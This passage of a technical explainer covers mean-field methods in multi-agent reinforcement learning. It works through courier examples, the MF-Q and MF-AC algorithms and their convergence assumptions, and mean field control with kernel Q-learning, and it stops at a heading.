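The policies must also treat the agents alike. Suppose a plan reserves depot A for couriers 1 to 50 and depot B for couriers 51 to 100. Swapping the current locations of couriers 1 and 51 changes how far they must travel but not the total count at each location, so the totals are not enough. Counting the two groups separately solves this. If each courier is at one of two locations, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs of counts. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) uses separate counts for each type of agent.

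Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exchangeable agents always have an optimal joint policy that treats them alike. The agents can still do worse if they all follow the same local rule. For two couriers in the same position, one symmetric optimum picks at random between the two ways of sending them to opposite depots, and the couriers again need a shared coin toss to carry it out.

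Counting agents can make planning harder when each agent makes its own observations. Suppose Karabulut and Braun's 12 agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and act twice. Each agent has eight deterministic policies, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies. A planner might instead look for a rule that maps the number of agents making each observation to the number taking each action. There are 13 possible counts of each kind, so there are 13¹⁴, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, such rules. Karabulut and Braun count how many agents follow each of the eight policies, which leaves 50,388 possibilities and still lets agents follow different policies.

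*PIC* (2019) describes a learned centralised critic with the same symmetry, so its output stays the same when the agents change order. An ordinary network has to learn from data that all 495 orderings in the example above have the same value. The *PIC* critic outperformed ordinary networks on a variety of tasks, including some with agents of different kinds.

Counts can cover only part of the population. In the model of *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (2018), an agent may observe how many others share its location or are nearby. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) combines action counts with sparse sampling of observations and reports planning with more than 1,000 agents in about six hours.

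### Taking the limit

Let x be the fraction of couriers at A, and let the team's reward be 4x(1 − x). This is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone goes to the same depot. If each of the N couriers chooses a depot by an independent fair coin toss, the expected reward is 1 − 1/N. Replacing the random fraction with its mean, 0.5, gives a reward of 1, so the error is 1/N, which is 0.01 for 100 couriers and 0.0001 for 10,000.

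The replacement works here because the reward is continuous, so a small change in x changes the reward only slightly. Suppose the reward instead depended on whether the number at A was odd or even. Counting would still be exact, but one courier could change the reward at any N, and the planner could learn nothing about the reward from the limiting fraction.

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes an economic counterpart to weak coupling, in which households take wages and interest rates as given because one household hardly affects them. These small influences can still matter in total. In the earlier waiting-time example, a courier who switches to A delays the others by half an hour altogether, and a planner for the team has to include this delay even when N is very large.

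The fraction can be unpredictable even when the agents are exchangeable. Suppose all the couriers follow a radio announcement that names A or B with equal probability. They are exchangeable, and each goes to A half the time, but the fraction at A is always 0 or 1. The team's reward is always 0, while a planner who used the average fraction would expect a reward of 1.

Much weaker links also matter. If each courier is equally likely to choose either depot, and any two couriers' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of the fraction at A is

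0.25 × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below 0.05, the value for 100 independent couriers, no matter how many couriers there are.

*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) restates a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman on what exchangeability guarantees for any k of N agents, each with c possible states. The k agents' joint probabilities differ by at most 2ck/N from those of a two-stage draw, which first picks a distribution at random and then draws each agent's state from it independently. For two out of 10,000 couriers and two depots, the bound is 0.0008. In the radio example, the first stage picks either "everyone at A" or "everyone at B". Taking the limit is safe only if the first stage has just one possible result.

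### Propagation of chaos

Couriers who start out independent stop being so once they react to crowding. But in a large and weakly coupled population, any fixed number of them remain almost independent, a result called *propagation of chaos*. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) explains that "chaos" means the agents are independent and have the same distribution, and "propagation" means that this persists over time.

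Suppose each courier tosses a fair coin on the first day. On the second day, each goes to A with probability 1 − x, where x is the fraction who went to A on the first day. Their second-day choices are correlated because they all depend on x, but the correlation is weak because x is usually close to 0.5. The correlation between two couriers is exactly 1/N, or 0.01 for 100 couriers and 0.0001 for 10,000. The standard deviation of the fraction at A rises from 0.05 on the first day to 0.07 on the second for 100 couriers, and from 0.005 to 0.007 for 10,000. It still shrinks towards zero as N grows.

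As the number of exchangeable agents grows, they become independent if and only if the population becomes predictable. *On Kac's Chaos And Related Problems* (2012) defines chaos as convergence of the empirical distribution to a non-random distribution. *Propagation of Chaos and Poisson Hypothesis* (2016) proves that if averages over exchangeable variables converge to fixed values, the variables become independent in the limit.

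Carmona and Laurière give a version for agents that follow a fixed policy. If each agent's next state depends continuously on its present state and on the population's distribution, then at any given time both the agent's state and the empirical distribution approach their limits as N grows. If the cost of each step is also continuous and bounded, the expected total discounted cost converges. Bäuerle proves a similar result for the best achievable value. Without common noise, the limit problem is deterministic, so a planner can calculate the population's path in advance. With common noise, the limiting distribution is itself random, and the agents are independent only once the shared shocks are known.

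Convergence at any given time does not guarantee accuracy over a long task with a fixed number of agents. If the 100 couriers keep following the same rule, each day's deviation carries over to the next, and the standard deviation reaches 0.40 by day 100. If they react half as strongly to crowding, the standard deviation stays below 0.06 indefinitely.

### Averaging

With only two depots, the fraction at A is both an average and the complete distribution. With five depots, the average is still the complete distribution if each choice is coded as a vector with a single 1, as in the mean-action method, because the mean vector then lists the share at each depot. Averaging loses information when different distributions have the same average.

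For example, suppose 50 of 100 couriers wait at kilometre 4 of a 20-kilometre road and the other 50 at kilometre 16. Their mean position is kilometre 10, but every courier is six kilometres from there. A customer at kilometre 10 has to wait, even though their distance to the mean position is zero.

Adding the variance may not help. Suppose instead that 18 couriers wait at each end of the road and 64 at kilometre 10. The mean is again 10 and the variance is 36 in both cases, but now 64 couriers are already where the customer is. The mean and variance are enough if the reward depends only on the couriers' average *squared* distance from the customer, which is also 36 in both cases, but not if it depends on how quickly the nearest courier arrives.

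A quantity can also be sufficient for one purpose and not for another. In Bäuerle's triangle example, an individual earns 1 at node 1 as long as the population's average position is far enough from 1. Each individual therefore needs to know only the average. But the five individuals at nodes 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 have an average position of 2 and earn 2/5 per head, while five individuals all at node 2 have the same average and earn nothing. A planner also needs to know the share at node 1, and must predict how both numbers will change.

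Some problems depend on a single number that is not an average. Guo and Laurière mention a meeting that starts once a certain proportion of the participants have arrived. If that proportion is 75%, and 80 of 100 people arrive at 9:00 and the other 20 at 9:50, the mean arrival time is 9:10 but the meeting starts at 9:00. If everyone arrives at 9:10, the mean is the same but the meeting starts ten minutes later.

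Averaging is attractive because it reduces computation. Carmona and Laurière compare the number of operations needed to simulate one time step with N agents. Evaluating every pair of agents takes a number proportional to N², about a million for 1,000 agents, whereas using a fixed number of averages takes a number proportional to N. Averages can also be much smaller than the full distribution. On a map with 10,000 cells, the distribution has 9,999 free numbers, while the mean position has two.

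### Value factorisation is already a population summary

The value decomposition method VDN adds up one number per agent. If all the agents share one network q, and p(h, a) is the fraction of them with history h and action a, then

q(h₁, a₁) + … + q(h_N, a_N) = N × Σ p(h, a) q(h, a)

The sum on the right is over all history-action pairs, so it is the average of q over the empirical distribution. VDN with parameter sharing therefore counts the agents and then averages over them, although it is usually described without reference to a mean field. Li and colleagues note that this combination produces a joint critic that does not depend on the agents' order.

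The summary is linear in the distribution, which limits what it can represent. If all the couriers have the same history, the joint value is N[x q(A) + (1 − x) q(B)], a straight line in x. A straight line is either flat or highest at one end, so it cannot represent a reward that peaks at an even split. Giving the network each courier's index allows different assignments but makes the summary depend on the couriers' identities again.

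Li and colleagues use a more flexible form called Deep Sets, which averages the outputs of a shared network φ over the agents and then passes the average through a second network g. With φ equal to 1 at A and 0 at B, and g(x) = 4x(1 − x), this form reproduces the couriers' reward exactly. Because g is curved, the couriers can no longer find the best joint action by each maximising its own term. Li and colleagues avoid the need for this by training a separate policy network alongside the critic. In their experiments, the method outperformed its competitors with fewer parameters.

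## Replacing the other agents' actions by their average

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of averaging in multi-agent learning. Each agent learns the value of its own action combined with the *mean action*, the average of its neighbours' actions. If 100 couriers choose among five depots, the other 99 choices become five shares, one for each depot, and there are still five shares with 1,000 couriers. As the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, the mean action leaves out the distribution of the neighbours' states, which mean field games and mean field control both use.

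Each agent may have its own reward, and all agents observe the state s. The method aims for a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy with zero exploitability.

### From pairs of agents to a mean action

The derivation starts by assuming that an agent's value is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour:

Qᵢ(s, a) = (1/n) Σₖ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ)

Here k runs over the n neighbours of agent i, and the designer decides who counts as a neighbour. Agents that are not neighbours can still influence each other through a chain of neighbours.

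Actions are again vectors with a single 1, so the mean ā lists the share of neighbours choosing each action. Each neighbour's action is this mean plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ. If three of four neighbours choose depot A and one chooses B, then ā = (0.75, 0.25). The deviation is (0.25, −0.25) for each of the three and (−0.75, 0.75) for the fourth, and the four deviations add up to zero.

Yang and colleagues next treat the pairwise function as a smooth function of aₖ and expand it around ā with Taylor's theorem:

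Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + ∇Qᵢ · δₖ + ½Rₖ

The gradient ∇Qᵢ is taken at ā, so it is the same for every neighbour. The first-order terms therefore average to this gradient times the neighbours' mean deviation from ā, which is zero. This leaves Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) plus half the average of the remainders Rₖ, which depend on the curvature of Qᵢ.

If M is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, each Rₖ lies between −2M and 2M, because the squared length of a deviation is at most 2. The total error is therefore at most M. Yang and colleagues drop this error term, arguing that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel.

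A slightly sharper bound shows what the error depends on. The average squared length of the deviations is 1 − |ā|², where |ā|² is the sum of the squared shares, so the error is at most

(M/2) × (1 − |ā|²)

This bound is zero if all the neighbours act alike and M/4 if they split evenly between two actions. It does not contain the number of neighbours, so adding more does not make it smaller. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) uses the same idea to summarise neighbours for agents built on language models, and accordingly uses the variance around the mean as its indicator of approximation quality. The remainders cancel only if the curvature is positive for some neighbours and negative for others.

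### Where the approximation really lies

With a finite set of actions, the Taylor error can be avoided. Suppose a courier at A earns 1 from each neighbour at B and 0 from each neighbour at A, and half of its neighbours are at A, so it earns an average of 0.5 per neighbour. Let x be a neighbour's entry for A, which is 1 if the neighbour is at A and 0 if it is at B. The curve 1 − x² gives the right earnings at both values, but it gives 0.75 at the mean of x = 0.5, an error of 0.25 whether there are four neighbours or 4,000. The straight line 1 − x also fits both values, and it gives exactly 0.5 at the mean.

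Nothing in the problem favours the curve, since no neighbour ever takes half an action. The same construction works for any number of actions. Define the pairwise function at a vector of shares as the weighted average of its values at the individual actions:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) = Σ_d ā_d Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, d)

Here d runs over the possible actions. This function is linear in ā, so M = 0 and the replacement is exact for any number of neighbours. (For continuous actions such as steering angles, intermediate values do occur and the curvature is real.)

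The main assumption is therefore the pairwise split, with the same function for every neighbour. It excludes any dependence on combinations of neighbours' actions or on which neighbour takes which action. For example, suppose a courier earns 1 when its two neighbours choose different depots and 0 when they both choose A or both choose B. An average of pairwise terms would give the mixed case the midpoint of the other two rewards, which is 0 instead of 1. Now suppose one neighbour starts near A and the other near B. If each goes to the nearer depot, they travel less than if they cross over, but the mean action is half A and half B in both cases.

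In practice, Yang and colleagues feed ā into a neural network, which need not be linear in ā. The network can represent the reward for two different choices, because the mean action of a known number of neighbours gives the exact count for each action. The counting argument for exchangeable agents therefore justifies the method better than the Taylor expansion does. But the network still can't tell the neighbours who cross over from those who don't. *Bi-level Mean Field* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises plain averaging for ignoring such individual differences, and instead averages within groups of similar agents.

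### The update rule and the two algorithms

After each step, an agent moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, with learning rate α:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + α [rᵢ + γ vᵢ(s′)]

The value vᵢ(s′) averages Qᵢ over the agent's own next action and its neighbours' possible actions. A courier choosing among five depots compares five numbers, no matter how many other couriers there are.

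The agent chooses its action with a *Boltzmann policy*:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s, ā) ∝ exp(β Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā))

The parameter β is the inverse of a temperature. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. (One version of the paper prints −β, which would favour the worse action. Another version has the correct sign.)

The definition is circular, since each agent's policy depends on the mean action and the mean action depends on everyone's policies. Yang and colleagues break the circle by letting agents respond to the previous mean action. Their algorithm MF-Q repeats these steps:

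1. Each agent samples an action from its Boltzmann policy, using the latest mean action of its neighbours. The algorithm then computes the new mean actions.
2. The agents act together. The algorithm stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and mean actions in a buffer of past experience.
3. For each agent, it draws a batch from the buffer and reduces the squared difference between Qᵢ and the target rᵢ + γvᵢ(s′). A slowly changing copy of the network computes the target. The stored mean action stands in for the next one, which is unknown.

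The second algorithm, MF-AC, trains the same Q to serve as the critic and adds an actor network for the policy. The actor follows the usual policy gradient, weighted by Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā).

Conditioning on the mean action also removes some of the noise from other agents' exploration. In the earlier ±1 example, the mean action gives the exact total contributed by the other 99 couriers. Once the network has learned to subtract that total, a courier's own effect is visible in a single trial instead of about 1,600.

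Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid whose opposite edges join up, so every agent has four neighbours. Each agent chooses up or down. It earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 if zero, one, two, three or four neighbours make the same choice. There is no state to track, so the target is just the reward. At one step an agent and all four of its neighbours choose down. The share of neighbours choosing up is 0, the reward is 2, and with α = 0.1 the agent's estimate for "down, with no neighbours up" becomes

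0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938

The paper gives this as 0.93 and labels the entry "up", but the label cannot be right because an agent choosing up would earn −2 here. Each such update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the true value of 2, so an estimate that starts at zero takes five updates to reach 0.82 and another 46 to come within 0.01 of the true value. The reward rises linearly with the number of neighbours who agree, so averaging their actions loses no information about the reward in this example.

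### What the convergence theorem requires

The main theorem covers games with finitely many states and values stored in a table. Under its assumptions, the values learned by MF-Q converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. Training must visit every combination of state and actions infinitely often, rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The policy must also keep exploring while becoming greedy in the limit, so a Boltzmann policy's temperature must fall to zero.

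The most demanding assumption is that every *stage game* encountered in training has a Nash equilibrium that is either a *global optimum* or a *saddle point*. A stage game is the one-step game in a given state whose payoffs are the agents' current value estimates. At a global optimum, every agent gets the most it could get under any joint policy. At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating, and each agent does at least as well if the others deviate.

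A team with one shared reward satisfies this as long as its members' estimates agree, because the joint action that is best for one member is best for all. Many ordinary games don't. Suppose two couriers must meet to hand over a parcel. They earn 2 and 1 if they meet at A, 1 and 2 if they meet at B, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at A is an equilibrium, but courier 2 would prefer B, and courier 2 loses if courier 1 deviates. Meeting at B fails in the same way with the couriers' roles swapped. The only other equilibrium, in which both choose at random, also fails. The assumption matters because each agent gets the same value at every qualifying equilibrium of a stage game, so its learning target doesn't depend on which one the agents play. Here courier 1's target would be 2 at A and 1 at B.

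Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong constraint, but say that in practice it "appears not to be a necessary condition" for convergence. They note that earlier work on Nash Q-learning, the method their proof builds on, found the same. Their experiments support the claim that training settles down in games the theorem doesn't cover. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure exploitability, so the experiments don't show how close the resulting policies are to a Nash equilibrium.

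The proof is also inconsistent about the temperature. One step shows that the mean action settles at a single point if agents keep responding to it. The main text says this requires a "sufficiently low temperature", but for two actions the appendix derives the opposite condition, that the temperature must exceed K/2, where K is a Lipschitz constant of Q.

To see why, suppose each courier in the example values a depot at the share of couriers who went to the other one. Then K = 1, so the temperature must exceed 0.5. Suppose also that the population is very large and every courier starts at A.

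| Temperature | Share at A in the following rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27, 0.61, 0.44, 0.53, … approaching 0.5 |
| 0.1 | almost 0, almost 1, almost 0, … without end |

The theorem requires the temperature to fall to zero, so it eventually leaves the range in which this part of the proof works.

The theorem also contains neither N nor an error term. Its proof tracks the values of full joint actions and treats the mean-field values as identical to them. The result is about learning and does not show how accurately the mean action summarises the other agents' actions.

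### The 2018 experiments

In the first test, Gaussian Squeeze, each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9. If the numbers add up to x, the team earns

G(x) = x exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

The reward peaks at 423, when the total is about 445. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions with a record of good rewards, and a version of MADDPG for discrete actions. With 100 agents, every method did very well. With 500 and 1,000, both mean-field methods learned the best allocation, while none of the four baselines learned. Yang and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to noise from other agents' exploration.

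The arithmetic of the task suggests some caution.

| Agents | Expected total if all choose at random | Reward at that total | Average choice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 422.7 | 4.45 |
| 500 | 2,250 | about 10⁻³⁴ | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.44 |

With 100 agents, random choices earn about 98% of the maximum reward on average, so that case can't separate good methods from bad ones. With 500 or more, a team that starts near random play sees practically no reward until it happens to reach much lower totals. This may explain the baselines' failure as much as the noise does. The reward is also not an average of pairwise terms, so the derivation does not cover it. The network can still represent it exactly, because an agent's own number and the mean action of all the others determine the total.

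The second test used the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Each of 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid sets its spin to up or down and earns more when its four nearest neighbours choose the same. In the known solution, nearly all the spins align at low temperatures, and this order breaks down above a critical temperature. Yang and colleagues measured the order as the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, divided by 400. Across temperatures, MF-Q gave almost the same curve as a standard Monte Carlo simulation, with the order breaking down at a temperature of about 1.2 in both. They describe this as the first solution of the Ising model by reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

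The match shows that the learning works, but it tests the approximation only weakly. With four neighbours, the share choosing up has five possible values, and each agent has two actions, so it needs to learn only ten numbers. The reward is exactly pairwise, and each agent responds to the actual choices of its own neighbours. Mean-field theory in physics replaces those choices with their expected value, which is a much cruder step and can fail badly on lattices.

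In the third test, two armies of 64 agents fought on a grid. Agents earned 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one, with small penalties for moving, wasted attacks and being hit. Each of four methods trained by playing 2,000 rounds against itself, and the trained armies then fought each other. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic method. Armies of 8, 144 and 256 gave the same ranking. But independent Q-learning, which ignores the mean action, did far better than MF-AC, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered at least as much as the mean action.

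Yang and colleagues did not test MADDPG in the battle because its critic needs a fixed number of agents, and agents die during the battle. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the battle, rewards and baselines, and excluded MADDPG for the same reason. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) states that the tests of MF-Q and MF-AC involved either a single neighbourhood or several nearly isolated ones, which is easier than overlapping neighbourhoods.

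### The missing comparison with shared PPO

None of the 2018 baselines was PPO with shared parameters, and sharing can make a large difference to PPO. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), MAPPO won 88% of games on one hard StarCraft map with shared networks and 11% with separate ones. On an easy map the figures were 100% and 99%.

Later comparisons with PPO mostly involve methods that summarise states rather than actions. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that its mean-field version of PPO matched or beat IPPO and MAPPO with 20 agents, even though it forces agents in similar states to use the same action probabilities. In *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States* (2021), a mean-field solution trained with PPO outperformed independent learners once there were enough agents, because the independent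 learners increasingly failed to assign credit. In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025), Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras give each of two competing teams a shared actor and a critic that takes only the two teams' state distributions as input, and they report better results than existing methods.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports tests with 10,000 agents that learn from recorded data, including an Ising task. Methods that model all the agents' trajectories jointly scored below 20% on the paper's normalised scale. The sequence model Oryx, which has no explicit mean field, did much better, trailing the paper's method by about 8 to 16 points on most datasets. These results suggest that population summaries help at large scale, but they don't show whether MF-Q itself would beat PPO with shared parameters.

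### How decentralised is the execution?

Yang and colleagues describe their algorithms as centralised training with decentralised execution. Whether MF-Q's execution is decentralised depends on who the neighbours are, because the trained policy still takes their previous mean action as an input. On the Ising grid, an agent only has to see what four neighbours just did. In Gaussian Squeeze the neighbours are all the other agents, so someone has to collect every choice and broadcast the result at each step. The message is short, ten shares for any N, but no agent could work it out alone. MF-AC is closer to the usual meaning of CTDE because its actor, as written in the paper, takes only the state, and the mean action enters through the critic. However, the theory for both algorithms assumes that each agent observes the full state.

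*Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) also criticises the one-step delay, warning that relying on past mean actions may slow agents' responses to one another. The delay matters most while opponents are adapting. It does little harm if the population is large and its behaviour has settled, because the last mean action is then close to the next one. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the previous mean action in its policy.

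Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and co-authors have tried to remove both dependencies. Their partially observable version from 2021 does not assume that agents have global information. They still aimed for a Nash equilibrium, and they assumed that an agent's beliefs keep the same mathematical form when new observations arrive, which is hard to verify in real environments.

In the next version, *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), each agent has a small network that predicts the *current* mean action from the agent's local state and the mean action it last observed nearby. After everyone has acted, the agent compares the prediction with what it saw and corrects the network. Each agent also learns its own policy from its own experience, so the agents need not be alike and training is no longer centralised.

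Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that an idealised form of their Q-learning algorithm reaches it. However, they assume that after some finite time every agent's estimate is exactly right within its neighbourhood, so the proof does not address the hardest part of the problem.

They tested the method in several games with 20 to 50 learning agents, repeating each experiment 30 times. In a battle of 25 against 25, their Q-learning version earned the most reward in training and won the most games afterwards, while MF-Q and MF-AC got stuck at a poor local optimum. It also won when 30 agents competed for limited food. But in a cooperative game where 20 tigers hunt deer, MF-Q almost matched it during training. This fits the criticism of the delay, since an outdated mean action should hurt performance more against opponents than among teammates. In a cooperative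 task with continuous actions, their actor-critic version beat PPO, but they did not include MF-Q in that comparison.

### When some agents are idle

Shan Yang argues in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) that the mean action is undefined unless every neighbour acts. In traffic or cloud computing, some agents decide while others wait or finish an earlier task. Yang also argues that filling the gaps with each idle agent's last action adds a bias that does not vanish as N grows. Counting "idle" as one more action would make the average computable but not very useful. If one of 100 couriers decides at each step, the mean action is about 99% "idle" and does not show where the idle couriers are.

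The proposed replacement is the population distribution μ, the share of agents with each observation, such as a location or a current task. Every agent has an observation whether or not it acts. If B of the N agents act, the expected distribution at the next step is a weighted average in which a share B/N of the population moves according to the policy and the observations of the rest change only through their surroundings. For example, suppose 60 of 100 couriers are at A. Ten couriers picked at random choose again, each choosing A with probability 0.3. If the others stay where they are, the expected share at A becomes 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57.

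Shan Yang proves that if agents' transitions do not depend too strongly on the population, the exploitability of the resulting equilibrium is at most C/√N, where C does not depend on how many agents act at each step. In a resource-selection game and a queueing game, the learning algorithm performed almost equally well whether one agent or all of them acted at each step.

The theory relies on a monotonicity assumption that is doubtful as printed. For any two distributions μ and μ′, with values V and V′ under the corresponding best policies, it requires

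Σ (μ − μ′)(V − V′) ≥ η |μ − μ′|²

The sum runs over the observations, and η is a positive constant. The paper states that congestion games naturally satisfy this condition. But if crowding makes a location less valuable, V is lower wherever μ is higher, so the sum is negative. The theorem that the equilibrium is unique also needs η to be larger than the paper's Lipschitz bounds seem to allow. The experiments therefore support the method better than the uniqueness theorem does.

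Replacing the mean action with μ also makes execution less local. The shared policy takes the agent's own observation and μ as inputs, so each agent needs to know the current distribution of the whole population. With MF-Q on a grid, an agent needs only the last actions of its four neighbours.

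## Planning for the whole population and handing each agent a local rule

Each MF-Q agent learns its own values and needs the latest mean action every time it acts. Mean field control instead gives the distribution of the agents' states to a planner, which picks one *local rule* for every agent. A local rule sets the probability of each action based on what an agent can see for itself, such as its own location. Choosing a rule for each distribution is a single-agent problem, although its states and actions are continuous.

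### The planner's problem

Let μ(s) be the share of agents in state s, let π(a | s) be the local rule, and let P(s′ | s, a, μ) be the probability that an agent moves to state s′. The next distribution is then

μ′(s′) = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. For a finite population this is only the expected next distribution. In the limit it is exact, because the agents' independent choices average out, so without common noise the planner faces no randomness at all. Write Φ(μ, π) for this next distribution and r(μ, π) for the average reward per agent. The best achievable value satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

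V(μ) = max over π of [ r(μ, π) + γ V(Φ(μ, π)) ]

The bracket is the planner's Q(μ, π), the value of using rule π now and the best rules afterwards. Carmona and Laurière prove that under continuity and compactness conditions this equation has a unique solution. The planner then has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same at every step. A computer can find the solution by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to a guess for V. Each round shrinks the largest possible error by the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error is a hundred times smaller after 44 rounds.

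For the couriers, the distribution is a single number x, the fraction at depot A. A local rule is two numbers: the probability u that a courier at A moves to B, and the probability w that a courier at B moves to A. The transition is

x′ = x(1 − u) + (1 − x)w

Suppose the reward at each step is 4x(1 − x) minus the share of couriers who move, with γ = 0.9. At an even split nobody needs to move, so V(0.5) = 10. These are some of the planner's options when 80% of the couriers are at A.

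| Local rule | Share moving | Next x | Reward now | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves (u = w = 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 9.05 |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin (u = w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 9.14 |
| u = 0.375, w = 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 9.340 |
| u = 0.358, w = 0 | 0.286 | 0.514 | 0.354 | 9.347 |

The last rule is the best. It stops just short of an even split because the last few moves would take away more reward than they would later add.

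The rule has to be random. If all the couriers at A did the same thing, the planner could only reach x = 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. A team always has an optimal joint policy without randomness if its members may follow different rules, but here they all follow the same one, so random choices are needed to split them up. With 100 couriers and u = 0.375, an average of 30 of the 80 at A leave, with a standard deviation of 4.3, whereas a planner who could instruct each courier separately would send exactly 30.

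### Why the value must depend on the whole distribution

An ordinary Q-table, with one entry for each state and action of a typical agent, cannot replace the planner because the right action also depends on how the population is distributed. For the couriers, the table would have one entry for leaving A and one for staying. Some couriers should leave A when x = 0.8 and none should when x = 0.2, but the same two entries would apply in both cases. The learned values would also depend on which distributions the population passed through during learning.

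Gu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, demonstrate this with agents that are in state 0 or state 1 and can try to switch. An agent's reward is its own state, minus the square of the population's average state, minus a penalty for the population's distance from a target distribution. They ran ordinary Q-learning for 10,000 steps from three different starting populations. The learned value of staying in state 1 was −3.24 if 99% of the population started there, −3.45 if half did and −3.78 if 1% did. Staying in state 1 had a higher learned value than leaving it in the first case, but the two actions were tied in the other two. The discount factor was only 0.5, so the starting population should have had little lasting influence.

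Even with the distribution among the table's inputs, a single agent's action does not determine what happens next, so the value needs the whole rule π as its second argument. Suppose x = 0.8 and nobody leaves B. If every courier at A leaves, the next x is 0, and if 37.5% of them leave, it is 0.5.

There is one case where the ordinary table suffices. If neither the rewards nor the transitions depend on the population, then

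Q(μ, π) = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) Q₁(s, a)

where Q₁ is the usual single-agent table. Gu and colleagues remark that training would then be central, while each agent would need only the local table Q₁ to act. However, the formula holds when the agents don't affect one another, which is when they have least need of a planner. It is also the same kind of linear average that value decomposition with a shared network produces, with the same limits.

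### Learning the planner's values

If the dynamics and rewards are unknown, the planner has to learn Q(μ, π) from experience. No table can list all the possible distributions and rules. In a follow-up paper, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, cover the continuous space with a finite grid. Every pair (μ, π) lies within a distance ε of some grid point. Their algorithm, MFC-K-Q, has two phases:

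1. The planner tries out rules until it has come within ε of every grid point at least once. For each point, it records the average reward and the average next distribution from nearby visits.
2. It applies the Bellman equation to all the grid points repeatedly. The next distribution usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm estimates its value as a weighted average of the values at nearby ones. The weighting function is the *kernel* that the K stands for.

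In the mean-field limit the population moves deterministically, so MFC-K-Q needs only one visit near each grid point. Ordinary Q-learning has to visit each entry many times to average out the randomness, and needs a carefully chosen learning rate, which MFC-K-Q does not use. The second phase of MFC-K-Q converges at a geometric rate.

The number of samples that MFC-K-Q needs does not depend on N. Q-learning on the full joint problem with two states, two actions and 100 agents needs a table with 4¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The mean-field grid for the same problem has about a thousand points at ε = 0.1, whether there are 100 agents or a million. But the grid grows quickly with the number of states and actions each agent has. With S states and k actions, the number of rules grows like (1/ε)^((k−1)S), and the number of grid points like (1/ε)^(kS−1).

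| Problem | Rules at ε = 0.1 | Grid points at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers: two depots, two actions | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Computers: four states, two actions | about 10⁴ | about 10⁷ |
| Couriers: five depots, five actions | about 10²⁰ | about 10²⁴ |

The second row is a running example in Carmona and Laurière's book. Each computer in a network is defended or undefended and infected or susceptible. For each of these four states, the planner sets the probability that a computer requests a change in protection, weighing the cost of protection against the cost of infections. A grid is practical for this problem but not for the one with five depots, even though each courier's own problem is still tiny.

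The bound on exploration time grows even faster, because it raises the number of rules to a power that depends on how many steps the planner needs to steer the population from one distribution to another. One passage in the paper describes the required number of samples as proportional to log(1/ε), but the theorem gives a power of 1/ε.

The convergence proof also requires the population to have a weak effect on individual transitions. If L is a Lipschitz constant for how the transition probabilities respond to the population's states and actions, the condition is

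γ(2L + 1) < 1

With γ = 0.9, L must be below 0.056. With γ = 0.5, it must be below 0.5.

#### The traffic experiment

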